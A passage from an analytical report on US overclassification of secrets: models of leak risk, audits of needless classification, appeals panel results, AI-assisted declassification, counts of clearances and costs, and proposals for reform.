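Suppose that n people hold a secret and that each has a chance p of losing it in a given year, by selling it, leaking it or being careless. If they act independently, the chance that all of them keep it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one loss is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, a secret held by 100 people has a 9.5 percent chance of getting out in a year, and one held by 1,000 people has a 63 percent chance.

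The n in this formula is the number of people who can get at one particular secret, which may be quite different from the number of clearances in the country. Suppose that 100 engineers know the radar's range and that the government then clears 1,000 supply clerks because it has classified the delivery schedules. If the clerks cannot open the engineers' files, the risk to the range figure stays at 9.5 percent. If everyone shares a network with weak internal barriers, it rises to 67 percent. The spread claim therefore depends on how well need-to-know works. It is also stronger if investigators have to hurry. With 200 holders and p at one in a thousand, the yearly risk is 18 percent, but if rushed vetting doubles p, it rises to 33 percent.

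David Robert Grimes, then a researcher at Oxford, tried to estimate p from real cases in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He wanted to show that hoaxes such as a faked moon landing would need too many people to keep quiet. He modeled exposure as a random event with a yearly rate of φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number of conspirators, which makes the chance of exposure within t years 1 − e^(−tφ). For small groups, this gives almost the same answer as the simpler formula. For huge groups, it underestimates the chance of exposure, because φ cannot exceed 1 and so the chance in the first year cannot exceed 63 percent, however many people know.

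He then worked backwards from three scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For PRISM, the internet surveillance programme that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency over six years, which gave a rate of about 4 in a million per person per year. The Tuskegee study, in which government doctors withheld treatment from black men with syphilis, gave nearly the same figure. Misconduct in the FBI's forensic laboratory, with 500 people over six years, gave 245 in a million, about sixty times higher.

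A secret known to 1,000 people has a 0.4 percent chance of getting out in a year at the lower rate, and about a 22 percent chance at the higher one. Grimes used the lower rate to calculate that no more than 502 people could know a secret if the risk of a leak is to stay below 5 percent over twenty-five years. At the higher rate, his formula allows only about eight.

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objected that Grimes's paper used only three cases, all of them exposed, although nobody can count the conspiracies that stayed hidden. He also criticised Grimes for treating whole workforces as if they knew the secret. The philosopher M R. X. Dentith, whom Hagen discusses, had pointed out that the people who exposed the scandals were not conspirators, and that the Tuskegee doctors had published their work in medical journals. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving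 conspiracy theories don't add up*, found a calculus error that made some of the chances of exposure fall over time, which is impossible. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the equation without changing the results for groups of constant size.

Using only exposed cases biases the estimate of p upward, while counting people who knew nothing of the secret biases it downward. If only 300 people had known about PRISM, the estimated rate would be a hundred times higher. Grimes argued that his high head counts outweighed the first bias, but he had no way to check.

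Hagen's other main objection was that a leak often fails to expose a conspiracy. An AT&T technician and two NSA employees had described parts of the agency's surveillance years before Snowden, with little effect, because they lacked his documents. This objection matters less for military secrets, since a spy has to convince only one foreign government. But people who expose wrongdoing have different motives from people who sell radar data, so a leak rate estimated from scandals may not apply to espionage. The formula's arithmetic is sound, but the value of p for ordinary classified information remains unknown.

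The spread claim would be wrong, or at least unimportant, if similar secrets with ten times as many holders did not get out noticeably more often. It would also need revising if most losses came from a few people with very wide access, because restricting their access could then help more than cutting the number of clearances.

### The case for classifying broadly

According to the mosaic argument, harmless facts can add up to a secret. A radar's transmitter power, antenna size and frequency might each look harmless, but an engineer who had all three could estimate its range. Ten such facts can be combined in 1,013 ways, and no official can check them all. Lin's scoring system reflects a related idea. Unlike the present system, it allows many Secret items together to matter more than one Top Secret item.

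This is a good reason to classify some harmless-looking information, but the argument has no limit, because almost any fact could be the missing piece of something. It also holds only if the adversary cannot get the other pieces. An agency could test it by giving skilled outsiders everything it proposes to release and asking them to work out what it wants to hide. If they repeatedly failed, that would be evidence against the need for such broad protection.

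Broad rules also save effort. If each of the 49 million derivative decisions that agencies reported for 2017 had taken ten minutes of careful thought, they would have occupied about 4,000 people full time. According to a history of classification by Arvin Quist that FAS hosts, programme managers once kept material out of automatic declassification because they lacked competent staff to decide what still needed protection. President Reagan's order dropped fixed classification limits of six and twenty years on the grounds that they had replaced officials' judgement. Lin thought that simple categories suited an age of paper, and that computers now made finer distinctions practical.

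A broad rule can therefore be easier for the person applying it but burden everyone who later handles the document. If the argument for simplicity is right, offices with narrower rules will work more slowly and let more real secrets out by mistake. If offices that narrowed their guides saw neither effect, the argument would be much weaker.

### Leaks that the government can live with

David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) that officials tolerate leaks because they find them useful, rather than simply failing to stop them. He noted that the government had prosecuted only about a dozen people for leaking to the media in the 96 years since the Espionage Act, eight of them under Obama. Officials use leaks to send messages to other agencies and the president, and an administration can use them to test ideas without taking responsibility for them. Leaks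 also reassure the public that it can learn some of what the government does, and they satisfy journalists and members of Congress who might otherwise demand reform of the classification system.

Pozen saw leaking as partly a way to work around overclassification. He described two stable arrangements, one with a lot of classification and a lot of leaking, and the other with little of either. He agreed that fewer secrets would mean fewer leaks, partly because people might then respect the rules more. But he thought that a more selective system might be extremely expensive to run, and that mistaken releases under it could do more damage than leaks do now. These doubts complicate the case for reform. A crackdown on leaks that left classification unchanged might also hurt agencies, because they would lose a channel they rely on.

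Sagar (2013) replied that Pozen understated how much legal and technological obstacles, and political pressure from a public with strong feelings about secrecy, explain why the government stops so few leaks. Computer logs offer a way to separate the two explanations. As logs make leakers easier to identify, prosecutions should rise steadily if the obstacles had held the government back, and stay rare if officials prefer to let most leaks pass. Pozen's wider claim, that the benefits of leaks to presidential power outweigh the harm, is much harder to check. He admitted that researchers would struggle even to identify which disclosures were leaks.

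## Audits and estimates of how much is classified without need

Most of these models depend on the share of classified material that does not need to be secret, which nobody has measured well. Well-informed people have defended figures close to 5 percent and close to 90 percent. The reader who weighs up the handling rules, for instance, stops following them once fewer than a fifth of the documents with a given stamp are real secrets. That reader has already stopped if 90 percent of the stamps are needless, but the problem barely arises if only 5 percent are.

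### Estimates from one percent to ninety

The lowest figures come from officials who ran the system. According to the Moynihan Commission, ISOO put needless classification at between 1 and 10 percent for more than a decade. Its staff reviewed nearly 11,000 documents for its 1992 report and concluded that agencies should not have classified 1.5 percent of them and that another 1.7 percent were questionable. In 1995 the Pentagon's inspector general called the department's process "fundamentally sound" and denied that needless classification explained the size of the department's holdings.

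People who read classified documents for purposes other than auditing gave much higher estimates of overclassification. In 1985 the staff of two House subcommittees proposed rules that would have disqualified about nine-tenths of the information then classified. Rodney McDaniel, former executive secretary of President Reagan's National Security Council, estimated that only 10 percent of classification was legitimate. Thomas Kean, the Republican chair of the 9/11 Commission, said that three-quarters of the classified material he read should not have been secret. Thomas Blanton repeated Kean's figure to Congress in *Testimony of Thomas Blanton* (2016). Blanton campaigns for less secrecy and directs the National Security Archive, a group at George Washington University that requests and publishes declassified records.

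At a hearing of the U.S. Congress in 2004, Christopher Shays, a Republican who chaired a House subcommittee, asked witnesses whether the government overclassified closer to 10 percent of its information or 90 percent. Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, first said she did not know, then guessed "50/50" under questioning, without citing any count of documents. J. William Leonard, then ISOO's director, said that agencies were classifying a growing amount of information in plain violation of the rules, though he gave no percentage. He also thought that for more than half of the information that did meet the rules, the drawbacks of secrecy to the country outweighed its benefits.

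Leonard's distinction explains much of the disagreement. ISOO's reviewers asked whether a marking broke the executive order, while the House staff asked what would still qualify for classification under their own stricter rules, so both could have been right about the same files.

Estimates can also be far lower for newly classified documents than for everything that remains classified. William Crowell, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, told the hearing that agencies wrongly classified 10 percent or less of their information on weapons and advanced technology at the outset. But much of it stayed secret after the technology had moved on, and he agreed that the figure came closer to 90 percent over time.

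The estimate also depends on whether one counts documents or pages. If a classified hundred-page report has one page of real secrets, someone counting documents finds no needless classification in it, while someone counting pages finds 99 percent. Shays, who leaned towards 90 percent, was thinking of individual pages and briefing slides.

None of these people had seen a random sample. Kean had read files about an attack that had already happened, and Shays was remembering briefings from officers. People can also weigh the same facts differently. Shays recalled an inspector general's study that found about 40 percent of chemical-protection masks leaked. The Pentagon kept it classified while the Army disputed the finding for six years. The study would have been useful both to an enemy with chemical weapons and to the soldiers who wore the masks.

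### Records pulled back from open shelves

Audits improve on these estimates because auditors check the documents themselves against a written standard. The most detailed audit began after the historian Matthew Aid objected in late 2005 to the removal of records from public shelves at the National Archives. Starting in 1999, federal agencies and the Archives' own staff removed at least 25,315 records because they thought the records might still be secret.

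ISOO's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) compared 1,353 withdrawn records with the executive order and the agencies' declassification guides. It counted a withdrawal as proper if at least some of the information in the record clearly still qualified for classification, improper if none did or if the agency had broken the rules on reclassifying, and questionable if the guide was vague or the case needed more research. It found 64 percent proper, 24 percent improper and 12 percent questionable, but the results varied widely between groups of records.

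| Who reviewed the records | Withdrawn | Sampled | Proper | Questionable | Improper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA (State Department intelligence files) | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA (files a researcher's collection had put online) | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

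The 24 percent figure needs some adjustment. The emergency management agency had released its 134 records years earlier, and the rules then in force prohibited classifying them again, so ISOO counted all 134 as improper, even if some contained real secrets. The sample also overrepresented small groups. The Air Force accounts for about 80 percent of the records in the table but only 30 percent of the sample. Weighting each group by its size lowers the improper share to about 12 percent and raises the questionable share to about 17 percent.

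On the other hand, the test for a proper withdrawal was lenient. About 45 percent of the proper withdrawals from the online files qualified only because a CIA official's name appeared in the list of recipients. Nearly all of these cases involved one of two names, and the CIA had already declassified one of those names elsewhere.

The Kennedy Library's result depended heavily on who was judging. ISOO considered 98 percent of the library's withdrawals proper. But the library had asked other agencies to review 612 of the withdrawn records, and they had ruled on 269 by the time of the audit. They found 156 fit for release in full, 88 fit for release in part, and only 25 that needed to stay entirely secret. The results probably differed because the auditors applied the guides as written, while the agencies could decide that a secret several decades old no longer mattered.

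The CIA also withdrew records that it knew were unclassified, to hide which of the withdrawn records it cared about. ISOO pointed out that withdrawals in general can increase the damage, because removing a record that people have already read or published can draw attention to it.

In *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006), Steven Aftergood's organisation, FAS, saw the result as a snapshot of classification across the government, and Leonard also thought the problems reflected the whole system. But the sample cannot support a government-wide percentage. The records were mostly decades old, which should raise the share of needless secrets, but reviewers had singled them out as suspicious, which should lower it, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

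### Marking errors and needless secrecy

Auditors who check current documents find many mistakes, but most are not cases of needless secrecy. A document can be missing a date, a source list or a classifier's name, or be marked perfectly, whether or not it contains anything worth protecting.

For its 2006 report *Managing Sensitive Information*, GAO, the audit agency that works for Congress, examined 111 classified documents from five offices under the defence secretary. It found at least one marking error in 83 percent of them and questioned the decision to classify in 26 percent. The sample was not random, so GAO did not extend these percentages to the rest of the defence department.

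In 2010, Congress passed the Reducing Over-Classification Act, which required inspectors general to review their own departments. For the DoD Inspector General's *DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2013), inspectors checked 220 documents for consistent markings and found discrepancies in 70 percent. They judged 23 documents, about 10 percent, to be "misclassified or over-classified". Misclassification includes other mistakes, such as a marking that is too low, so by their judgment at most about 10 percent of the sample was overclassified. The inspectors wrote elsewhere that they had seen only a few cases of overclassification.

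The most common error was in the block that should state who classified the document and on what authority. A reader who wants to dispute the marking then cannot tell whom to ask, though the error doesn't itself keep harmless information secret. The inspectors found an error in every email they checked, and blamed software that filled in a default marking, which users accepted without thinking. One template automatically marked a page Secret even though its only content was a statement that there was nothing significant to report. The department planned to remove the defaults and make people choose. The National Security Council had a similar system by the mid-1990s. It would not send or print an internal email until the writer had certified whether the email needed classification. A former official told the Moynihan Commission that this had helped reduce how much the Council classified.

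In *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark*, Aftergood's organisation, FAS, criticised the inspectors for treating classification as a matter of procedure and hardly examining what was being kept secret. The criticism is fair, because the inspectors judged documents only by the order's standards, not by the stricter test the Moynihan Commission had wanted. They also reviewed 254 classification guides and found nothing classified outside the eligible categories, but this check could not detect the habit of classifying by rote whatever fell inside them.

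More than 60 percent of the derivative classifiers the inspectors questioned had seen similar information classified at different levels. Most of them then used the higher level in their own documents, to be safe. If other staff copy those documents and do the same, overcautious markings can spread and displace lenient ones. Staff also overused the marking that bars foreigners from seeing a document. One office got permission to share information with foreign partners, then learned that those partners had gone through a similar process to give it to the United States in the first place.

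The DoD Inspector General's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2016) found that the Pentagon had fully carried out two of the inspectors' 13 earlier recommendations and partly carried out the rest. Of 109 new or revised classification guides, 103 (94.5 percent) included instructions for challenging a classification, compared with 37.5 percent of the guides checked in 2013. Challenges were still uncommon, and only 135 of the 1,988 derivative classifiers surveyed said they had ever made one, formally or informally.

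The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed a sample of documents from fiscal year 2012 and found no sign of widespread misclassification. But several documents had unclassified information marked as classified, and many had missing or incorrect markings. At the Transportation Department, 35 of 49 sampled products classified as Confidential or Secret were marked incorrectly.

The most recent government-wide checks come from ISOO, which inspected five agencies in the 2024 fiscal year. Its staff read 161 classified documents and found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent. The most common problem was failing to list the sources when a document drew on several. Some documents had the wrong classification period, which is overclassification if the period is too long. ISOO did not say how many such documents there were or how many documents should have been unclassified. The sample was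 narrow, since four of the five agencies mostly read other agencies' secrets and produced few of their own. One agency had reported creating hundreds of classified documents, but most were email replies and forwards.

ISOO found faults in eight of the nine classification guides it reviewed that year. It also visited an agency whose guide met the rules but went unused. None of the employees the inspectors interviewed knew the guide existed.

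These audits somewhat support the respect claim, since people who took the rules seriously would presumably make fewer mistakes. But confusing instructions would cause the same mistakes, and many of the Pentagon's classifiers complained of conflicting guidance. The audits provide little evidence about dilution, because none of them compared offices with many needless secrets to offices with few.

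### What the appeals panel released

Anyone can ask an agency to review a particular classified document for release. If the agency refuses, and refuses again on appeal, the requester can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Six bodies supply its members: three departments (State, Defense and Justice), the national security adviser's staff, the National Archives and the intelligence director's office. The CIA can add a representative for its own information. Most of these bodies keep secrets themselves, but Blanton testified in 2016 that the panel had overruled agencies more than 70 percent of the time.

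The panel's 2024 results were similar. It decided 14 appeals covering 33 documents, and released 20 in full and six in part. The documents it released in full were short, so they made up only 140 of the 436 pages. In one case, the panel released in full a set of papers on American involvement in Laos in 1961 that the government had kept entirely secret for six decades.

The 70 percent figure cannot be applied to all secrets, because the documents that reach the panel are not a representative sample. Requesters choose documents that they expect to be releasable, mostly old ones, and the few who persist through two refusals probably have the best cases. Agencies have also already released the documents they did not mind giving up. The results do show that when other officials review contested documents, they often disagree with the agencies' judgements. The panel may also be too cautious. Leonard,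 who served as its executive secretary, told Congress in 2004 that he thought even the documents it voted to keep secret were overclassified.

The panel is also very slow. At 14 decisions a year, it would need more than 80 years to clear its backlog of about 1,200 appeals. In August 2026 ISOO changed the procedures:

- Staff will look for appeals that could set a precedent, so that one ruling on a type of information can settle many cases.
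- Where an agency never gave the requester a decision in time, the panel can vote to send the case back, and staff will track whether the agency then answers.
- Each ruling will explain what it means for agencies' classification guides. Agencies will have to confirm that they have updated them, and ISOO's inspectors will help to check.

The change to the guides could matter most, since so many markings come from them. Agencies already had to follow the panel's rulings, but Blanton complained in 2016 that they seemed to have learned nothing from them, so requesters had to keep making the same arguments. Sending cases back to the agencies is riskier, because it would shorten the queue even if agencies that missed the first deadline also missed the next.

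### Predicting what officials will classify

Blanton also gave Congress examples of reviewers contradicting each other, and one of a reviewer contradicting himself. In a review of White House emails from the 1980s, an experienced official blacked out the middle of a message to Colin Powell, then the deputy national security adviser. A little over a week later, he blacked out the top and bottom of the sender's copy instead. Both times, he judged that releasing the hidden parts would do serious damage, though the two versions together revealed the whole text. He later told Blanton that different stories had probably been in the news each time. Because an advocate chose this example, it does not show how often such contradictions happen.

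Software can be used to look for inconsistent classification on a larger scale. In the 2016 study *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, Renato Rocha Souza, Matthew Connelly and colleagues analysed nearly a million State Department cables from the 1970s that the government had since released. They trained programs to predict from a cable's features whether officials had classified it. Officials were more likely to classify messages about international negotiations or military operations, and messages between senior people. The programs identified 90 percent of the classified cables and wrongly flagged fewer than 11 percent of the unclassified ones. If 200 of 1,000 cables were classified, the programs would find 180 of them and wrongly flag fewer than 88 others.

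Officials were therefore following recognisable patterns when they classified cables. But a high score for the software does not show that the markings were justified, because the software would also learn to repeat consistent errors. If diplomats classified every cable about a negotiation, including the ones on hotel bookings, it would do the same and score well. When the researchers examined cables on which the software and the officials disagreed, they found many that officials seemed to have overclassified and others that they seemed to have underclassified. An agency could use such disagreements to choose which documents a person should check.

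The State Department has since used AI on the same kind of record, because it has too many old cables for people to review. ISOO reported that the department began a pilot in 2022, released the first cables reviewed this way in late 2023, and had processed 450,000 by June 2024. It then started a second pilot for public requests for records. The Pentagon is working with a university laboratory on a design for automatic declassification review. ISOO gave no error rate for any of these projects, so its account is evidence of the software's speed but not its accuracy.

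Software that reviews cables also needs a threshold for how sure it must be that a cable is harmless before releasing it. If the managers who set the threshold face the same lopsided penalties as other officials, they will set it high, and the software will withhold too much for the same reason that people do. Unlike a person's judgment, though, the threshold is a written number that an inspector can read and question. The software's error rate would also need a baseline. The department could give the same few hundred cables to several experienced reviewers separately and count how often they disagreed. If they disagreed on one cable in five, software that disagreed with one of them that often would be doing no worse than another reviewer.

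## Counts of secrets, clearances and costs, before and after reform

Auditors see a few hundred documents at a time, but official totals cover the whole government. These totals can help show whether a reform reduced the number of secrets, the number of people cleared to see them, or the cost of guarding them, but they cannot show how many secrets are needless. ISOO has published most of the totals for secrets and costs, by fiscal years that end in September.

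| | Mid-1990s | Intermediate figure | Latest comparable figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifiers | under 5,400 (1995) | 2,362 (2011) | 1,661 (2024) |
| Classification decisions a year | 3.6 million (1995) | 80.2 million (2013) | 49.5 million (2017) |
| People with clearances | about 3 million | 5.15 million (2013) | 4.2 million (2019) |
| Reported cost | over $5.6 billion (1995) | $16.9 billion (2016) | $18.4 billion (2017) |

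### Fewer classifiers, more markings

In the early 1970s almost 60,000 officials could make original classification decisions, many of them because colleagues saw the authority as a sign of status. The Moynihan Commission reported that agencies had cut the number to fewer than 5,400 by 1995. It had fallen to 2,362 by 2011, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). ISOO counted 1,661 in 2024 and thought many of them still did not need the authority. At one agency, four officials held it and none had used it in nearly 15 years.

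Original decisions have fallen too. The Moynihan Commission counted about 3.6 million decisions of all kinds in 1995 and said six percent were original in a typical year, which implies a little over 200,000. Price's *National Archives* (2017) relays an official announcement of 39,240 original decisions in 2016. The number rose to 58,501 in 2017.

Derivative decisions, by contrast, rose from about 3.4 million in 1995 to 49.4 million in 2017. Cutting the number of original classifiers could not prevent this, because virtually anyone with a clearance can mark a document derivatively. The cuts may even have turned original decisions into derivative ones. Some agencies told the Commission that they were making fewer original decisions because they relied more on classification guides. Once a fact is in a guide, every later marking based on it counts as derivative, so original decisions can fall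 while the amount of secret material grows.

The mix of classification levels also changed. The Commission found that 9 percent of classified information was Top Secret and 20 percent Confidential. In the Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President*, 19 percent of derivative decisions were Top Secret and under 8 percent Confidential. Officials may be choosing higher levels than they need. But the same shift would appear if intelligence staff, who work on Top Secret networks, had begun to write more emails than everyone else.

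The time limits that officials set on new secrets have varied widely. They chose ten years or less for 70 percent of original classification decisions in 2011, 30 percent in 2016 and 66 percent in 2017. ISOO called the 2017 figure the start of an upward trend, but the share had only returned to about its 2011 level.

### Why the decision counts stopped

A derivative classification total counts how often people repeat secrets, which can be very different from the number of secrets. Suppose an analyst emails one Secret sentence to five colleagues, and each replies to everyone, quoting it. That produces six classified emails containing one secret. If the office used a single shared document instead, the count would be one, although the same people would know the same thing. In 2024, ISOO's inspectors found that most of the classified documents one agency had reported were replies and forwards.

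Agencies also estimate their derivative totals rather than counting every document. In its report for 2017, ISOO wrote that these estimates were increasingly hard to verify because records were now a mixture of paper and electronic files. It thought the trend might still mean something, since many agencies used the same method each year. But the trend is also doubtful. ISOO described the drop in 2017 as the first in four years, yet the total that Lin used for 2013 was 80.2 million, and the announcement for 2016 implies about 53 million for 2015. On those figures, derivative classification fell by about a third between 2013 and 2015, a period in which ISOO reported no fall.

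The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) has published no government-wide counts of classification decisions since then. According to Lauren Harper of the Knight First Amendment Institute, it stopped because the agencies' data was too poor and inconsistent to use. ISOO told the president in its next annual report that reforming its data collection would take several years and need help from the White House, Congress and the agencies. Harper was still asking for standard measures in September 2026. Stopping the counts was defensible, because a bad number can mislead people more than no number. But it means nobody outside the government can tell whether any reform since 2017 has changed how much agencies classify.

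The annual totals also leave out everything that is already secret. In 2017 reviewers examined 83.8 million pages, most of them at least 25 years old, and released 55 percent. ISOO had found that agencies followed their declassification guides fairly well, so it concluded that the guides were too cautious. It could not estimate how many of the withheld pages were waiting for another review at 50 years. In 2024 agencies reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff working mainly on declassification, 539 of them on freedom of information requests.

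### What secrecy costs

The Moynihan Commission put the cost of protecting classified information at more than $5.6 billion in 1995. Agencies estimated $18.4 billion for 2017, and their contractors another $1.5 billion. Consumer prices rose by about 60 percent over that period, so the real cost roughly doubled. Most of the money went to vetting people, guarding buildings, protecting classified computer systems, and managing and planning security.

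Cost does not seem to follow the number of markings closely. Between 2016 and 2017, derivative decisions fell by 10 percent while government spending rose by 9 percent, and total spending divided by total decisions rose from about $306 to $371. This would make sense if most of the money pays for networks, buildings and vetting that an agency needs however much it classifies. It is evidence against the version of the dilution claim in which each needless secret takes a fixed share of the security budget. But a single year of estimates is weak evidence, and a sustained cut in classification might eventually let an agency close a secure building or network.

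Later cost figures are less reliable and less complete. Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. ISOO could not tell whether spending had changed that much or agencies had changed their accounting. Its report for 2024 gave no total cost for the whole system.

### How many people hold clearances

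In 1997 the Moynihan Commission estimated that three million government and industry employees, roughly everyone with a clearance, could mark information as classified. The government began counting clearance holders systematically only in 2010. FAS's *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* reports 4,917,751 in October 2012, and notes that the number may have been higher at some points in the Cold War. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *2013 Report on Security Clearance Determinations* reports a further increase of 232,628, to a peak of about 5.15 million.

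The total then fell for three years. Aftergood (2015) reported that it dropped by more than 635,000, or 12.3 percent, in 2014. Most of those people had been eligible to see secrets but had no access to any, though the number with access also fell, by 164,000. The total was 4,249,053 in 2015, according to FAS's *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*, and just over 4 million in 2016.

These cuts had little to do with the volume of secrets. *Government Security Clearances Continue to Drop, Backlogs Remain*, by the watchdog group POGO, attributes them to Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013, the mass shooting at the Washington Navy Yard that year, and repeated cases of incomplete or fraudulent background checks.

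By October 2019 the number of cleared people had risen again, to 4,243,937. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) suggests that the increase came from efforts to reduce a backlog of investigations. Approvals, including renewals, rose by 44 percent in a year, so part of the growth may have been delayed approvals for people already hired. Contractors made up about a quarter of cleared people and more than a third of those cleared for Top Secret.

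Newer totals are not comparable with these. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) gives about 5.4 million for October 2022, but that figure includes people eligible for a sensitive post as well as those eligible to see secrets. GAO also checked 305 statistics on clearances at seven agencies and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete. Most of the inaccurate figures were wrong by at least half. GAO did not choose the agencies at random, but they are responsible for reporting on more than 90 percent of the people concerned.

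The most recent figures cover the Pentagon without four of its intelligence agencies. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, read the official chart as showing that the number of people eligible for access to secrets rose from about 4.6 million in 2021 to 5.5 million in early fiscal 2026. The number with actual access stayed between 2.2 and 2.4 million, so by early fiscal 2026 more than three million people were eligible but had no access. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, said in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the spring quarter of 2026 that both groups were still growing. It attributed the growth to a surge in hiring by the armed forces and federal law enforcement, and said that the count includes people who have left but remain eligible.

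### Reforms as experiments

If any of the main reforms since the 1990s worked, it should have left some trace in these figures. A good test would also compare losses of secrets before and after each reform, or between agencies that changed a lot and those that changed little.

Several measures of secrecy fell in the 1990s, though agencies would probably have classified less even without reform because the Cold War had just ended. In *Government still too good at keeping secrets* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1997), Aftergood reported that new classification was at a record low of around 3 million decisions a year. The Pentagon had cut its approved special access programmes from 200 in the late 1980s to about 150, and the intelligence agencies had cut their compartments by more than half. The programme counts left out subcompartments, which limit access to parts of a single programme,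 so an agency could merge two programmes on paper and keep the old barriers inside the new one. The Pentagon committee that reviewed programmes each year looked at their cost, schedule and performance, but not always at whether their extra security measures were worthwhile. No yearly clearance counts exist for the period, and the Commission did not compare losses.

**Satellite imagery.** When the government lowered most of one type of imagery to Secret in 1995, the number of classified images did not change, but many more soldiers could see them. The change reduced the need for Top Secret clearances. If a secret is more likely to leak when more people can see it, the change also raised the chance that any given image would leak. The government evidently thought the benefit to soldiers outweighed that risk. In 1997, the Moynihan Commission counted wider use as the gain and gave no evidence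 on whether more images had leaked.

**The Reducing Over-Classification Act.** Three years after Congress passed the act in 2010, agencies were still reporting 80 million classification decisions a year, and the number of clearances had peaked. Both later fell, but clearances fell for the reasons POGO gave, and the fall in decisions may partly be an artefact of counting. The inspectors general the act sent into agencies checked markings and procedures but did not measure losses. Even with better procedures, staff made only 721 formal challenges to classification in 2017, 24 percent fewer than the year before and about one for every 69,000 derivative decisions. The six largest intelligence agencies received three in total. Reviewers upheld the marking in 88 percent of cases.

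Obama's 2009 order gave agencies two years to review all their classification guides. *ISOO Spurs Agencies to Perform Classification Review* (Aftergood, 2011) describes ISOO's instructions, which barred officials from being the only reviewers of guides they had written and required agencies to name exactly which facts no longer needed protection. For example, a guide should protect a specific part of a weapon rather than the whole weapon. The review was modeled on one the Energy Department carried out in the mid-1990s, which released many areas of nuclear information and increased protection for a few very sensitive ones. Aftergood warned that if the new review achieved nothing, there would be very little hope for reform.

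ISOO judged that the second round of reviews, in 2017, produced more consistent guidance than the first. Agencies brought in more technical experts for the second round and reviewed 2,865 guides, cancelling 221 and consolidating 533, which left 2,154 in use. The Pentagon alone had reported more than 2,000 in the 1990s. Merging guides does not release any of the facts in them, and ISOO's figures count guides, not facts. The best result came from the agency that analyses satellite imagery, which merged all its guides into one. For each entry, the new guide explains why the information needs protecting, what damage disclosure could do, and how to discuss the subject without classifying it. An inspector could use such a guide to test whether staff classify less when they know the reason, but ISOO reported no such test. Original classification decisions fell and then rose again between the two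 reviews.

**Britain's three levels.** In 2014 Britain replaced a longer list of security markings with three: Official, Secret and Top Secret. ISOO wrote in its report for 2017 that the British had "successfully implemented" the change, but gave no measure of success. It counted the result as two levels, since Official covers ordinary government business. Papers that had been Confidential might have moved down to Official, reducing the number of secrets, or up to Secret, increasing it. Without a count of where they went, we can't tell from the British case whether simpler levels reduce overclassification. The Moynihan Commission had found no evidence that they would.

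The United States has nearly made the same change informally. ISOO noted that agencies already use only two levels of clearance, two of computer security and two of physical protection. In 2024, only four officials were limited to classifying at the Confidential level, down from 37 in 2017. Abolishing that level would simplify the rules but would affect fewer than one in twelve derivative decisions.

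### Whether clearances follow secrets

If classifying more forced the government to clear more people, the number of classification decisions and the number of people with clearances should move together over long periods. From 1995 to 2017, neither type of decision tracked clearances. Derivative decisions rose more than fourteenfold and original decisions fell by nearly three-quarters, while the number of cleared people rose by roughly a third. The comparison with derivative decisions proves little, however, because their total is a very poor measure of how much is secret.

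Between 2013 and 2016, clearances fell by about 20 percent and classification decisions by about 30 percent. But the government was cutting clearances because of the Snowden leaks and the Navy Yard shooting, so a drop in secrecy is unlikely to have caused the cuts. The cuts could have reduced the number of classification decisions, since fewer cleared people write fewer classified emails.

Staff numbers better explain the recent changes in how many people hold clearances. The officials responsible for clearances attribute the growth since 2018 to hiring and faster vetting, and do not mention the amount of classified information. Wars and contracting probably explain much of the earlier growth, from about three million people in the 1990s to 4.9 million in 2011, a period that includes the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. But there were no systematic counts between those dates, so the figures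 cannot show whether the growth coincided with the wars.

The spread claim could still be true. Hiring determines how many people join, but classification helps determine what share of them need a clearance. If the manuals, schedules and messages a new sailor handles were unclassified, the navy could hire the same number of sailors and clear fewer of them. The change to satellite imagery shows that classification levels can have this effect. The evidence lacks an estimate of how many posts require a clearance only because of needless markings. An agency could make one by sampling a few hundred cleared posts, listing the secrets each person used in a year, and having reviewers judge which deserved protection.

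The number of clearances also overstates how many people could leak secrets. The three million people in the Pentagon's count who are eligible but have no access cannot easily leak secrets they never see. They may still weaken protection by taking up investigators' time. The government now monitors cleared people continuously through automated record checks. In one quarter of 2026, the number of alerts awaiting further investigation at the main vetting agency rose from 9,000 to 27,000. Ending eligibility for people who no longer need it would reduce that load without declassifying anything.

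### Reform proposals and a new kind of secrecy

The White House began a review of the classification rules in June 2022. ISOO reported that the review had identified some important improvements but had led to no new policy by the end of fiscal 2024. The review also unintentionally led many agencies to slow or pause their work on the new system for controlled unclassified information, because they expected the rules to change.

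Congress also tried to reform classification. After classified papers were found in the homes of Biden, Trump and Pence, senators from both parties introduced the Classification Reform Act and the Sensible Classification Act in 2023. The bipartisan Classification Reform for Transparency Act followed in 2024 and proposed a task force on classification standards. None of these bills put the general rules into statute. When Harper published her proposals in September 2026, nearly thirty years after Moynihan's commission had asked for a law, executive orders still governed almost everything except nuclear information.

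Harper's first proposal is such a law, with a task force under ISOO to define "damage to the national security" strictly. She also wants Congress to:

- fine the senior leaders of agencies that habitually overclassify, and pay staff who successfully challenge a marking;
- require agencies to count their decisions in a standard way and publish audits;
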